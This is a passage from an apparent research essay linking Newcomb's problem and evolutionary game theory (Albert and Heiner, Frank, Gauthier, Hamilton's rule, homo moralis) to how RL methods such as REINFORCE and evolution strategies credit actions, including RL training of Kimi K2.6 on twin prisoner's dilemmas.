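*An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem* (Max Albert and Ronald Heiner, 2001; journal version 2003) applies this approach to a model in which members of two populations, predictors and "predictees", meet in random pairs. The predictor observes the predictee's type and can predict the predictee's choice from it.

The two types of predictee calculate expected utility differently. One type follows the Backtracking Principle, accounting for its own predictability, and takes one box, much as under EDT. The other follows the Disconnection Principle, ignoring its own predictability, and takes both boxes, as under CDT. Both types want money equally, so selection here acts on their reasoning rather than their preferences.

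Suppose the prizes are the usual 10 and 5, a predictor earns 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and each predictee leaves offspring in proportion to its payoff. Predictors who see a predictee's type do best by filling the box for backtrackers only. Backtrackers then earn 10 and the others 5, so the ratio of backtrackers to the others doubles every generation. If backtrackers start at 1% of the population, they make up 56% after 7 generations and more than 99% after 14.

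The result is different if predictors can't see a predictee's type. They then do best to fill every box when most predictees are one-boxers and no box when most are two-boxers. If one-boxers start at 90%, every box is full at first, and one-boxers earn 10 while two-boxers earn 15. After six generations, one-boxers are down to 44%. Predictors then stop filling boxes, so the remaining one-boxers earn nothing and leave no offspring.

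Albert and Heiner conclude that evolution favours the Backtracking Principle "given predictability". They add an explicit causal analysis to prove that the result doesn't rest on unusual causal assumptions, such as a choice that affects an earlier prediction. This is plausible because, in the model, a predictee's type influences both the predictor, who observes it before deciding whether to fill the box, and the predictee's later choice. The choice itself has no effect on the box. Selection depends on each type's average payoff. A backtracker who took both boxes at the last moment would get 15, but selection doesn't reward that deviation because backtrackers don't make it.

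The model is therefore good evidence about what selection favours when predictors can read types, but weaker evidence about whether they will be able to read them. According to *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018), the economist Larry Samuelson objected to the indirect approach because its applications considered only a few possible preferences and relied on perfect observation. Both objections apply here. The model has only two types, so it excludes an agent that resembles a backtracker but takes both boxes.

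### Visible, hidden and partly visible preferences

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya developed a more general theory in 2007. They allowed any preferences over the outcomes of a game and varied the probability that players observe each other's preferences. If players always observe them, or do so often enough, only efficient outcomes, meaning those with the highest total payoff, can be stable, as Heller and Mohlin report in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (2019).

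The prisoner's dilemma used to train Kimi K2.6 shows why. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Suppose everyone has preferences that lead them to cooperate with someone who is certain to cooperate, and to defect if there is any chance that the other player will defect. They all cooperate and earn 1. If a newcomer likes to defect, the others recognise this and defect too, so the newcomer earns 0. Randomising doesn't help the newcomer, because the others defect against that too.

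When preferences are hidden, a newcomer who defects earns 2 from each cooperator, and defection spreads. Ely and Yilankaya proved in 2001 that with hidden preferences a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, meaning that no player could raise its material payoff by changing only its own behaviour. In the same year, Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo showed that selection on hidden preferences favours material self-interest if players meet at random in a large population. Other preferences can survive if they lead to the same behaviour. In Newcomb's problem, hidden types lead to two-boxing for the same reason that evolution strategies two-box when the predictor can't see the perturbation.

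Partial observation can make both universal cooperation and universal defection unstable. Let v be the probability that a player sees the other's preferences, independently of whether the other player sees theirs. If everyone cooperates unless they see that their partner is a defector, a defector earns 2(1 − v), which exceeds the 1 that cooperators earn from each other when v is below one half. Universal defection can be invaded by newcomers who defect against everyone except those they recognise as fellow newcomers. When two newcomers meet, both recognise each other with probability v², and each earns 1. Only one recognises the other with probability 2v(1 − v), and the payoffs are then −1 and 2, or 0.5 on average. Newcomers therefore earn v² + v(1 − v) = v on average from each other and 0 from the defectors, who earn 0 from everyone, so newcomers have an advantage whenever v is above zero.

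Dekel and colleagues found that even a strict Nash equilibrium, in which any deviation would lower the deviator's payoff, can become unstable when players observe each other's preferences only very rarely. In their model, players who observe these preferences see them with certainty. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, shows that if players instead receive an almost uninformative signal, every strict Nash equilibrium is stable, however often they receive it. In the prisoner's dilemma, newcomers who relied on such a signal would mistake many defectors for their own kind and lose 1 each time.

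The efficiency result is also less decisive when the players come from separate populations, as predictors and predictees do. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* notes that a game may then have many outcomes in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. If predictors earn 1 for being right, Newcomb's problem has two such outcomes. One is one-boxing with a full box, which pays the predictee 10 and the predictor 1. The other is two-boxing with a full box, which pays the predictee 15 and the predictor 0. Efficiency rules out two-boxing with an empty box, but ruling out two-boxing with a full one requires the predictor's interest in accuracy.

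### Conscience and constrained maximization

The economist Robert Frank had already suggested how people's preferences might become visible to others. In a 1987 paper that Albert and Heiner cite, he asked whether a self-interested person who could choose a utility function would want one with a conscience. A person with a conscience gives up what they could gain by cheating unnoticed, just as a one-boxer gives up the transparent box. But if others can see that a person has a conscience, they will offer that person opportunities that depend on trust. Frank thought that emotions such as guilt commit people to honesty, and that signs like blushing reveal these emotions because such signs are hard to control.

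Frank also expected honest and dishonest people to coexist, since checking a partner takes effort and few people will bother when nearly everyone is honest. The same happens in Newcomb's problem if looking at a predictee's type lowers the predictor's payoff by 0.1. When fewer than 10% of predictees are two-boxers, a predictor does better to fill every box without looking. Two-boxers then get 15 and multiply until looking is worthwhile again. The populations are in balance when 10% of predictees are two-boxers and half the predictors look, because a two-boxer then gets 5 or 15 with equal chance, which averages 10, the same as a one-boxer gets. The populations may keep cycling around this balance instead of settling at it.

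The philosopher David Gauthier distinguished two dispositions in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). A straightforward maximizer does whatever pays best given what others do. A constrained maximizer cooperates with those it expects to cooperate and defects against the rest. Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their disposition better than chance but not with certainty.

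How clearly people must be able to see one another depends on how many constrained maximizers there are. Let r be their share of the population. Suppose two of them recognise each other and cooperate with probability m, a straightforward maximizer exploits a constrained one with probability e, and in all other meetings both players defect. With the payoffs above, a constrained maximizer earns rm − (1 − r)e on average and a straightforward one earns 2re. Constrained maximization pays better if

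m/e > (1 + r)/r.

When constrained maximizers are half the population, successful recognition must be more than three times as likely as exploitation. The required ratio falls to two when almost everyone is a constrained maximizer and rises to eleven when only a tenth are. Constrained maximizers can therefore persist once they are common much more easily than they can spread when they are rare.

Heiner (2002), in *Robust Evolution Of Contingent Cooperation In Pure One-Shot Prisoners' Dilemmas. Part I*, reports that cooperators who protect themselves by choosing their partners or deciding when to leave can't survive when most others always defect, if searching for another partner lowers their payoffs at all or future payoffs are discounted at all. AlphaGalileo's *Cooperation Beats Selfishness More Often Than Scientists Thought* describes more optimistic findings from mathematical models, simulations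 and populations of AI agents, in which cooperation became robust once individuals responded differently to different opponents. This supports Gauthier's claim that discrimination matters, but leaves open whether defectors can learn to pass as cooperators.

### Handshakes and mimics

In 1990 the economist Arthur Robson described how a "secret handshake" can help cooperation begin. A few mutants send a message that the rest of the population doesn't notice or can't benefit from noticing. They behave like everyone else towards outsiders but choose the efficient action with each other. In the coordination game described earlier, mutants who use the handshake to coordinate on the action with a payoff of 2 would outcompete a population stuck on the action with a payoff of 1. The handshake may fail if the population already uses every available message, because the mutants then can't recognise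 each other.

Once the better action has spread in the coordination game, nobody gains by giving the handshake and then doing something else. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, a second kind of mutant can give the handshake and defect, earning a payoff of 2 from each cooperator it deceives. These mutants can then replace the cooperators, who had used the handshake to replace the original defectors.

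One-boxing is open to the same kind of mimicry. Suppose that predictors fill the box for anyone who carries the mark of a one-boxer, and that 1% of carriers initially take both boxes. These mimics get a payoff of 15 and honest one-boxers get 10, so the ratio of mimics to honest one-boxers grows by half each generation. After 12 generations mimics outnumber honest one-boxers, and predictors that aim for accuracy stop relying on the mark. If faking the mark reduces a mimic's payoff by more than 5, mimics do worse than honest one-boxers, and honest one-boxing survives.

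Frank's involuntary signals therefore also need explaining. Heller and Mohlin cite a review by Robson and Samuelson, who point out that facial expressions and their link to feelings also evolved, and that animals and people often mislead others. Robson and Samuelson consider the indirect approach incomplete until a single model covers how preferences, signals about them, and reactions to those signals evolve.

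Heller and Mohlin take a step towards such a model. Each agent has a utility function and a level of cognitive sophistication, and higher levels reduce fitness more. When two agents of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other. A successful deceiver sees the victim's preferences and can make the victim believe anything about what the deceiver will do. If deception fails, or if the two have the same level, they see each other's preferences and play a Nash equilibrium based on them.

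Heller and Mohlin compare the gain from deviating with the "effective cost of deception". To find it, they divide each higher level's cost by its chance of deceiving an agent of the lowest level, then take the smallest result. In the prisoner's dilemma above, defecting on a cooperator gains 1. Suppose a higher level costs 0.3 and deceives half the time, so its effective cost is 0.6. A mutant that defects when its deception works and cooperates when it fails earns 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 − 0.3 = 1.2, more than the 1 that honest cooperators earn. If the level cost 0.6, the mutant would earn only 0.9.

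There is a proof that in almost all games only efficient outcomes can be stable, even when the effective cost of deception is low. If agents of one type played inefficiently with each other, a mutant could copy their behaviour towards everyone else but use a secret handshake to recognise its own kind and do better with them. If players can also punish each other, an efficient outcome is stable exactly when the gain from deviating is smaller than the effective cost of deception. So in a prisoner's dilemma where that cost is too low, neither cooperation nor defection can be stable.

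The efficiency result depends on equally sophisticated agents seeing each other's preferences perfectly. Heller and Mohlin stress that the results depend heavily on what players can observe when nobody is deceived. If these agents could also hide their preferences, the handshake would be less reliable and inefficient outcomes could persist.

### How accurate must the predictor be?

Mimics, poor signals and careless observation all make predictors less accurate. Suppose a predictor fills the box for a share h of one-boxers and a share f of two-boxers. One-boxers earn 10h on average and two-boxers earn 5 + 10f, so one-boxers earn more only if h − f exceeds 0.5. A predictor that rarely fills the box for two-boxers can meet this condition even if it leaves the box empty for many one-boxers. With h = 0.6 and f = 0.05, one-boxers earn 6 and two-boxers earn 5.5.

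If the predictor reads both types correctly with the same probability R, then h = R and f = 1 − R. One-boxing then loses its advantage when R falls to 0.75, the same threshold as for the exact gradient.

However, predictors that maximise their accuracy will also take into account how common each type is. If 95% of predictees are one-boxers and the signal is 90% accurate (R = 0.9), someone who looks like a two-boxer is still more likely to be a one-boxer, so the predictor should fill every box. Two-boxers then earn 15 and spread. If only 5% are one-boxers, the predictor should leave every box empty, and two-boxers spread again. Predictors use the signal only when the share of one-boxers is between 1 − R and R. The table shows the results with prizes of 10 and 5 when predictors adjust quickly.

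| Accuracy R | One-boxers earn when predictors use the signal | Two-boxers earn | One-boxers must start above | Final share of one-boxers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7 | 8 | – | 0% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 7 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 6 | 10% | 90% |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 0% | 100% |

At an accuracy of 0.9, one-boxers come to make up most of the population but never all of it, and a group smaller than 10% dies out. With Nozick's amounts, an accuracy of 0.6 is well above the threshold of 0.5005, yet one-boxers spread only if they start above 40% of the population, and their share stops growing at 60%. A group too small to spread under random pairing could still grow if its members were matched more often than chance with predictors who expected one-boxing.

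## What does selection favour when like meets like?

Selection can favour cooperation even when individuals cannot tell cooperators from defectors. Cooperators only need to meet each other more often than they would by chance, which is called assortment. This can happen because relatives often share genes and neighbours often pick up habits from the same people. A cooperator is then more likely than a defector to have a cooperating partner, even though the partner does not respond to its type.

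### Payoffs when pairing is correlated

The philosopher Brian Skyrms connected assortment with decision theory in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994). He used replicator dynamics, the model in which types that do better than average spread. Let V(A, B) be the payoff to strategy A against strategy B. If individuals pair at random, every type meets the same mix of partners, and the expected payoff of A is

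U(A) = Σ P(B) V(A, B),

where P(B) is the share of the population that plays B. Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice has the same form, with probabilities that don't depend on the act. If pairing is correlated, the partners of A-players are a different mix from the population as a whole, and the formula becomes

U(A) = Σ P(B | A) V(A, B).

Richard Jeffrey valued acts in this way in *The Logic of Decision*, the book on which evidential decision theory (EDT) is based. Selection under correlated pairing therefore ranks strategies the way EDT ranks acts, with population frequencies in place of an agent's degrees of belief.

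In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 2, 1, 0 and −1, a cooperator earns 2P(C | C) − 1 on average and a defector earns 2P(C | D), where C and D stand for cooperating and defecting. The cooperator's advantage is 2r − 1, where

r = P(C | C) − P(C | D)

measures assortment. The table shows a population in which half the members cooperate.

| r | Cooperator's chance of a cooperating partner | Defector's chance | Cooperator earns | Defector earns |
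|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Cooperators do better than defectors exactly when r exceeds 1/2, whatever their share of the population. Defecting still yields 1 more against any given partner, but above that threshold cooperators gain more than 1 by meeting cooperators more often than defectors do.

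The sampled policy gradient also compares average rewards conditional on the action. It favours defection because an agent and its copy draw their actions independently, so r is zero. In the training runs of *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, r was slightly negative. In the earlier example of a group with 14 cooperators and 2 defectors, a cooperator faced 13 other cooperators and a defector faced 14, so r was −1/15.

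### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton published a condition for the spread of altruism, now known as Hamilton's rule:

rb > c.

Here c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient and r is the relatedness between them. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator loses 1 and its partner gains 2. So c = 1 and b = 2, and the rule requires r to exceed 1/2. In general, a cooperator always loses c, and its chance of receiving b is higher than a defector's by r, so its advantage is rb − c.

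Early work defined r by ancestry, as the chance that two relatives share a gene inherited from a common ancestor. It is 1/2 for full siblings, which puts them exactly at the threshold in this game, and 1/4 for a grandparent and grandchild. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour*, use the difference in conditional probabilities instead, which covers correlation from any source. They show that the share of cooperators, p, changes in each generation by

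Δp = (rb − c) × p(1 − p) / w̄,

where w̄ is average fitness. If everyone has one offspring plus their payoff, and r = 0.8, cooperators go from 50% to 60% of the population in one generation.

The economist Theodore Bergstrom arrived at the same measure of assortment. Bergstrom, in *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation*, studied individuals hardwired to cooperate or defect. Every meeting of a cooperator with a defector is also a meeting of a defector with a cooperator, so p(1 − P(C | C)) must equal (1 − p)P(C | D). Combined with the definition of r, this gives

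P(C | C) = r + (1 − r)p

P(C | D) = (1 − r)p.

When like meets like, each individual in effect meets its own type with probability r and a random member of the population otherwise. Even very rare cooperators then meet each other with probability r. If r stays above 1/2, they can spread from any starting share, unlike the one-boxers who had to be common before predictors would rely on an imperfect signal of their type.

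Assortment can change as the population changes. *Models of Assortative Matching* (Bergstrom, 2012) distinguishes a model with a fixed index, which corresponds to the geneticist Sewall Wright's coefficient of inbreeding, from one in which individuals meet at random but are more likely to pair with their own type. If r varies with p, cooperators gain only at values of p where r exceeds 1/2.

### Partly selfish, partly Kantian

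Hardwired cooperators don't choose anything. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, let selection act on preferences instead, as in the indirect evolutionary approach. Individuals know how common each kind of preference is but not what their own partner wants, and each plays a best reply given its preferences. With random pairing, selection on such hidden preferences favours self-interest, as Ok and Vega-Redondo showed. With assortment it favours a mixture:

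u(x, y) = (1 − κ) V(x, y) + κ V(x, x).

Here x is the individual's own strategy and y the partner's. V(x, y) is the payoff the individual gets, and V(x, x) is what it would get if its partner also played x. Alger and Weibull compare the V(x, x) part to Immanuel Kant's principle of acting only on rules one could want everyone to follow. They call an individual with this utility function *homo moralis* and κ, a number from 0 to 1, its degree of morality.

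Their main result is that the stable degree of morality equals the index of assortment, κ = r. Suppose a few newcomers play x in a population that plays y. Each newcomer meets another newcomer with probability r and a resident otherwise, so newcomers earn (1 − r)V(x, y) + rV(x, x) on average. This is the utility function above with κ = r. Residents who maximize it already play the best strategy for a newcomer, so no newcomer can do better by playing differently. The proof requires the residents' best reply to be unique.

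A simple public-goods game, a special case of an example in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II* (Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen, 2023), illustrates the result. Each player's contribution x adds 2x to both players' payoffs and costs the contributor x². A selfish player contributes 1, *homo moralis* contributes 1 + κ, and both players do best if each contributes 2. At r = 0.5, residents who contribute 1.5 earn 3.75 each, while rare newcomers who contribute 1 or 2 earn 3.5.

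For strategies that vary smoothly, *homo moralis* is in equilibrium where

action term + κ × predictor term = 0,

with the partner's strategy in the role of the prediction. At κ = 0 this is the condition for the sampled policy gradient to stop, and at κ = 1 it is the condition for the exact gradient to stop. In Death in Damascus with a travel cost of 1, κ = 0.5 gives a probability of staying of about 0.533, which lies between the sampled gradient's 0.55 and the exact gradient's 0.525.

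*Evolutionarily stable preferences* confirms that a simple preference for maximizing one's own fitness is no longer stable under assortment. Alger and Weibull note, however, that pure self-interest survives any amount of assortment if a player's payoff doesn't depend on the partner's strategy, because the moral and selfish choices are then the same.

### Could altruists do as well?

An altruist values its own payoff plus a fraction α of its partner's, V(x, y) + αV(y, x). In the public-goods game, an altruist with α = r contributes 1 + r, as *homo moralis* does. Alger and Weibull argue that the two can behave very differently in other games, which suggests that selection would favour morality over altruism, but Akdeniz and colleagues dispute this.

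Their first objection is to the definition of stability. Residents count as stable if they earn more than newcomers in every equilibrium, so they also count as stable when no equilibrium exists and payoffs are undefined. Alger and Weibull acknowledge that a type can win by such a "walk over", and suggest restricting the theory to concave utility functions, which guarantee that an equilibrium exists.

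Akdeniz and colleagues also tried to restore the missing equilibria by letting players randomize. *Homo moralis* preferences can be extended to random strategies in two ways. Under the first, *homo moralis* and altruists can behave differently, but altruists then earn more and can invade. Under the second, *homo moralis* resists invasion, but every equilibrium among its members is also an equilibrium among altruists. They found the same two results when they let the two players take different roles.

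The objection weakens the claim that selection produces Kantian reasoning in particular, because concern for a partner can lead to the same behaviour. The case against pure selfishness still stands, since altruists with α = r also give weight to their effect on others.

### What spreads and how individuals choose

Okasha and Martens ask a related question, whether evolved organisms behave as if they were trying to maximize their inclusive fitness. Biologists often add this claim to Hamilton's rule, which is only the condition for a type to spread. Okasha and Martens take inclusive fitness to mean an organism's own payoff plus r times its partner's. They compare the outcome of selection with the Nash equilibria of a game between rational players who have this utility function.

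When payoffs are additive, meaning that a cooperator's help is worth the same to every partner, cooperating changes inclusive fitness by rb − c whatever the partner does. Rational players therefore cooperate exactly when selection favours cooperation.

Selection and inclusive-fitness maximization can favour different actions when two cooperators together produce an extra amount d. Suppose r = 0.25 and d = 0.45, so mutual cooperation pays 1.45. When nearly everyone cooperates, a rare defector meets a cooperator with probability 0.75 and earns 1.5 on average, so defectors can invade. Defectors also earn more at every other share of cooperators, so cooperation disappears. But a player who maximizes inclusive fitness would value cooperating with a cooperator at 1.45 + 0.25 × 1.45 ≈ 1.81 and defecting at 2 − 0.25 = 1.75. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium for such players, even though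 selection eliminates it.

A formula that the biologist Alan Grafen proposed in 1979 gives the right answer in both cases. A strategy's value is r times its payoff against itself plus 1 − r times its payoff against the partner's actual strategy. This is the *homo moralis* formula with κ = r. In the example, it gives 1.45 for cooperating with a cooperator and 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 for defecting against one. Okasha and Martens prove the match only for pairs of asexual organisms with constant r, and don't assume that it extends to more complex populations.

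Hamilton's rule can also be rewritten to cover the extra amount. In *Kin Selection and Its Critics*, Birch and Okasha (2015) distinguish three versions of the rule: a general one that is always true, an approximate one for weak selection, and a special one that needs stricter assumptions. The general version replaces b and c with averages estimated by regression. Those averages change with the share of cooperators, so they can't describe a fixed goal that an organism pursues, as Okasha and Martens point out.

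Even with additive payoffs, behaviour doesn't reveal how an individual reasons. A selfish individual cooperates when 2r − 1 is positive if it treats its own choice as evidence about its partner's. So does an individual who reasons causally but values its partner's payoff at r times its own, because cooperating lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2, which it values at 2r. Martens develops this parallel in *Hamilton Meets Causal Decision Theory*. Biologists can count either the help an organism receives, given its type, or the help it causes others to receive, weighted by relatedness. The two methods are mathematically equivalent, but Martens argues that only the second separates the causes clearly, and he compares its structure to that of causal decision theory (CDT).

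Hamilton's rule therefore does not show that an individual ought to reason evidentially. A cooperator who knows its own type already knows its chance of having a cooperating partner, and defecting this once would raise its payoff by 1. An individual unsure of its type could still learn something from its choice. Selection depends on the average payoffs of types, and these considerations affect those averages only if they change what members of a type do.

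### Selection within and between groups

The Price equation, which earlier explained why REINFORCE gives one-boxing no credit for full boxes, can separate two effects of selection. Let z be 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector, and let w be fitness. If offspring have their parent's type, then

w̄Δp = Cov(w, z) = Cov(W, Z) + E[Cov(w, z) within a group],

where W and Z are the averages of w and z in each group. The first part on the right measures selection between groups and is positive if groups with more cooperators grow faster. The second measures selection within groups and is negative if defectors do better than cooperators in the same group.

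A pair is the smallest group. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn an average of 1, a mixed pair 0.5 and two defectors 0, so selection between pairs favours cooperation. Selection within a mixed pair favours defection, because the defector earns 3 more than the cooperator. The table gives the between-pair and within-pair parts of selection as multiples of p(1 − p).

| r | Between pairs, (1 + r)/2 | Within pairs, −3(1 − r)/2 | Total, 2r − 1 |
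|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
| 0.5 | +0.75 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 0.8 | +0.9 | −0.3 | +0.6 |
| 1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |

Assortment increases the between-pair part of selection because it makes pairs differ more, and it shrinks the within-pair part because fewer pairs are mixed. For any b and c, the total is rb − c, so Hamilton's rule and the group calculation predict the same change. Philosophers of biology still dispute whether the two are equivalent in general. *Kin Selection* examines this question using Price's mathematics.

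When members of large groups pair at random within their group, r is the share of the total variation in z that lies between groups. With these payoffs the two parts are r and −(1 − r), so cooperation spreads if more than half the variation is between groups. Take two large groups of equal size, one with 90% cooperators and one with 10%, so that r is 0.64. If each member's number of offspring is one plus their payoff, the share of cooperators falls to 85% in the first group and 2% in the second. But the cooperators' share of the whole population rises from 50% to 55%, because the first group grows by 90% and the second by only 10%.

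The gain doesn't last if the groups stay separate, because defectors keep spreading inside the first group, which soon makes up most of the population. The overall share of cooperators reaches 60% after two generations but falls to 38% after five. If individuals instead formed new groups every generation with the same assortment, cooperators would continue to gain. Whether cooperators gain overall therefore depends on the payoffs, how much groups differ, and whether anything renews those differences as selection within groups reduces them.

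A commenter on the Kimi experiment raised the same issue for language models. Developers might train several models separately, such as Kimi, Qwen and Gemma, and make more use of those whose copies cooperate best. The commenter asked whether selection between models or within them would be stronger. If the other models learned to defect as quickly as Kimi did, they would all cooperate at similar rates after training, and developers would have little basis for choosing between them.

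## When does optimizing expected return agree with evidential decision theory?

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks options by their expected reward conditional on choosing them. When the options are whole policies, EDT usually ranks them by expected return, as the exact gradient and evolution strategies (ES) do. When they are single actions, the ranking depends on how well the agent already knows its own policy.

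### Conditioning on a policy

EDT values a policy π at E[return | the agent chooses π], while J(π) is the average return when the agent runs π and the environment responds. The two are equal if choosing π gives no evidence about the payoffs beyond the environment's response to π. Training normally meets this condition, because the algorithm sets the parameters and no hidden fact about the payoffs influences which ones it tries. In the numerical example, both values are then 10 for always one-boxing and 5 for always two-boxing.

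Oesterheld (2019) remarks in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* that reinforcement learning algorithms usually choose policies, because the value of an action depends on what the agent will do afterwards. But an algorithm that outputs a policy can still score individual actions. REINFORCE, for example, compares actions drawn from one known policy, so it corresponds to an evidential agent that knows its own action probabilities and chooses a single action.

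### Doing what has worked well

Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, calls it trivial to prove that the law of effect, the rule of repeating what earned high rewards before, leads to EDT. One way to see it is to let the agent record the average reward that followed each action a. As rounds accumulate, that average approaches

E[r | a] = Σ P(y | a) r(a, y),

where y is the prediction and r(a, y) the reward. This is the value that EDT assigns to a, so an agent that picks the action with the best average picks the one EDT recommends.

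The argument assumes that the agent scores actions, and that actions and predictions have the same correlation in the present round as in the record. Which choice EDT favours then depends on the record. If the record covers many players who faced a predictor with 90% accuracy, one-boxers average 9 and two-boxers 6, so EDT favours one-boxing. If it covers one agent with p = 0.5 whose random draws the predictor couldn't see, one-boxing averages 5 and two-boxing 10, so EDT favours two-boxing.

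The agent must also have tried every action. Someone who wrongly believes that a $10 bill on the table is worthless will always take the $5 bill beside it and never discover the mistake. The usual remedy is to try actions at random occasionally. But if the predictor can't see the random draws, the action in these trials is independent of the prediction, and the average returns become 10p for one-boxing and 10p + 5 for two-boxing. This is why the value-based learners that Bell and colleagues studied can't settle on one-boxing, even though they do what has worked well.

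### How well the agent knows its own policy

Suppose an agent is unsure of its own p, the probability that it takes one box. Its beliefs about p have mean m and variance v. The predictor knows p and fills the box with probability p.

From the agent's standpoint, the chance of one-boxing is m. The chance of one-boxing and finding a full box is the average of p², which is m² + v. The chance of two-boxing and finding a full box is the average of p(1 − p), which is m − m² − v. Dividing by the chance of each action gives

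P(full | one) = m + v/m

P(full | both) = m − v/(1 − m).

The gap between them is v/(m(1 − m)). One-boxing is worth 10 × P(full | one) and two-boxing 5 + 10 × P(full | both), so the evidential agent takes one box exactly when

v/(m(1 − m)) > 1/2.

This ratio measures how much the agent can infer about the prediction from its own action. Relatedness plays the same role in Hamilton's rule, where it measures how much an individual can infer about its partner's behaviour from its own. The table gives four sets of beliefs with m = 0.5. For Beta(a, b), a standard distribution for unknown probabilities, the ratio is 1/(a + b + 1).

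| Beliefs about p | Ratio | One-boxing is worth | Two-boxing is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1, or Beta(1, 1) | 1/3 | 6.67 | 8.33 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), which favours extreme values | 1/2 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Either 0 or 1, equally likely | 1 | 10 | 5 |

With Nozick's amounts, the ratio only has to exceed 0.001. An agent with uniform beliefs then values one-boxing at about $666,700 and two-boxing at about $334,300.

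Self-knowledge can therefore change the agent's choice. If an agent with uniform beliefs observes n of its own past choices, the ratio falls to 1/(n + 3), whatever those choices were. After 998 observations, the agent would take both boxes even with Nozick's amounts, and even if it had taken one box every time before.

This calculation treats p as a fixed fact that the agent discovers. If the agent's present reasoning will determine p, it may instead believe that p will be 1 if it concludes that it should one-box and 0 otherwise. The ratio is then 1, and one-boxing is worth more. Discussions of EDT in Newcomb's problem are usually about such an agent.

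### Crediting actions across different policies

The same condition appeared earlier for a learner that credits each action with its average reward across runs with different weights. To derive it, let p have mean m and variance v across the runs, with the predictor responding to each run's own p. If z is 1 for one-boxing and 0 for two-boxing, the direction of the update depends on the covariance of z and the reward r:

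Cov(z, r) = E[zr] − E[z]E[r] = 10(m² + v) − m(5 + 5m) = 10v − 5m(1 − m).

The learner reinforces one-boxing exactly when v/(m(1 − m)) exceeds 1/2, which is the same condition under which an uncertain evidential agent chooses to one-box.

The covariance has two parts, as in the Price equation for groups. Runs with a higher p earn more, which contributes 5v. Within each run, two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing, which contributes −5(m(1 − m) − v).

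| Values of p in the batch | Between runs | Within runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0 | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| Uniform | +0.42 | −0.83 | −0.42 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | +0.63 | −0.63 | 0 |
| Half 0.9, half 0.1 | +0.80 | −0.45 | +0.35 |
| Half 1, half 0 | +1.25 | 0 | +1.25 |

ES credits a run's parameters with the run's whole return, so only the between-run part matters. That part is positive whenever the policies differ, and ES needs no threshold. If REINFORCE computes each score from the weights that produced the action, it follows only the within-run part, which is never positive.

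Comparing each response only with others to the same prompt can hide the between-policy part. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes training Kimi K2.6 this way on 32 prompts, chosen so that its cooperation rate varied from prompt to prompt. Suppose Kimi had cooperated 95% of the time on half the prompts and 5% on the rest. Across all prompts, cooperating would have averaged 0.81 points and defecting 0.19, but within each prompt, defecting would still have earned 1 point more than cooperating.

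### The tickle defence

Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that a rational agent always has enough self-knowledge for EDT to recommend two-boxing. His argument is known as the tickle defence, after an example in which a player feels a tickle in one finger exactly when the million is in the box. The tickle provides all the available evidence about the box, so the player's choice adds none.

Eells claimed that a "metatickle", T, is always available, namely the agent's knowledge of its own beliefs and desires. Some common cause C must explain why the prediction matches the choice, and Eells assumed that C influences a rational agent's act A only through those beliefs and desires. As Khan sets out the argument, it follows that

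P(A | T, C) = P(A | T, not C).

Probabilistic independence is symmetric, so for an agent that knows T, the act gives no evidence about C or the box. In the numerical example, p plays the role of T, and knowing it makes v zero. A policy-gradient learner automatically has access to p because it computes the score from its exact action probabilities.

Brian Skyrms objected that deliberation may end before the agent has this knowledge. He assumed that the gap between P(full | one) and P(full | both) closes only as the agent becomes certain of what it will do. Suppose the gap is 4x(1 − x), where x is the agent's current probability of two-boxing. With prizes of 10 and 5, one-boxing looks better when the gap exceeds 1/2, so when x is between about 0.15 and 0.85. An agent that starts in this range becomes more inclined to one-box until x falls to about 0.15, where the two acts are equally good and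 deliberation stops. With Nozick's amounts, it stops at x = 0.00025, where the agent is almost sure to take one box.

Huttegger replies that an agent has no reason to stop thinking there, since its act is still evidence about the box and further reflection could uncover more. In his model, the gap keeps shrinking during deliberation whatever the value of x. The agent may lean towards one-boxing at first, but it starts moving towards two-boxing once the gap is small enough, and it ends up certain to two-box. If the gap starts at 0.8 and halves each round, this change happens after one halving with prizes of 10 and 5, and after ten with Nozick's amounts.

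The result depends on how far reflection can close the gap. David Lewis accepted that a fully self-aware agent can't face a Newcomb problem, but thought decision theory should also guide agents who are only partly rational. Huttegger replies that his aim is to compare the best versions of the two theories. He concedes that the gap may remain if the agent believes the predictor knows more than it does about how it chooses. With a million at stake, a gap of just over 0.001 makes EDT favour one-boxing, so the defence requires almost perfect self-knowledge.

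It also doesn't make the two theories agree in every problem. Khan applies the same model to Death in Damascus and finds that the outcome can depend on exactly how the gap closes, whereas in Newcomb's problem every way of closing it leads to two-boxing.

### The smoking lesion

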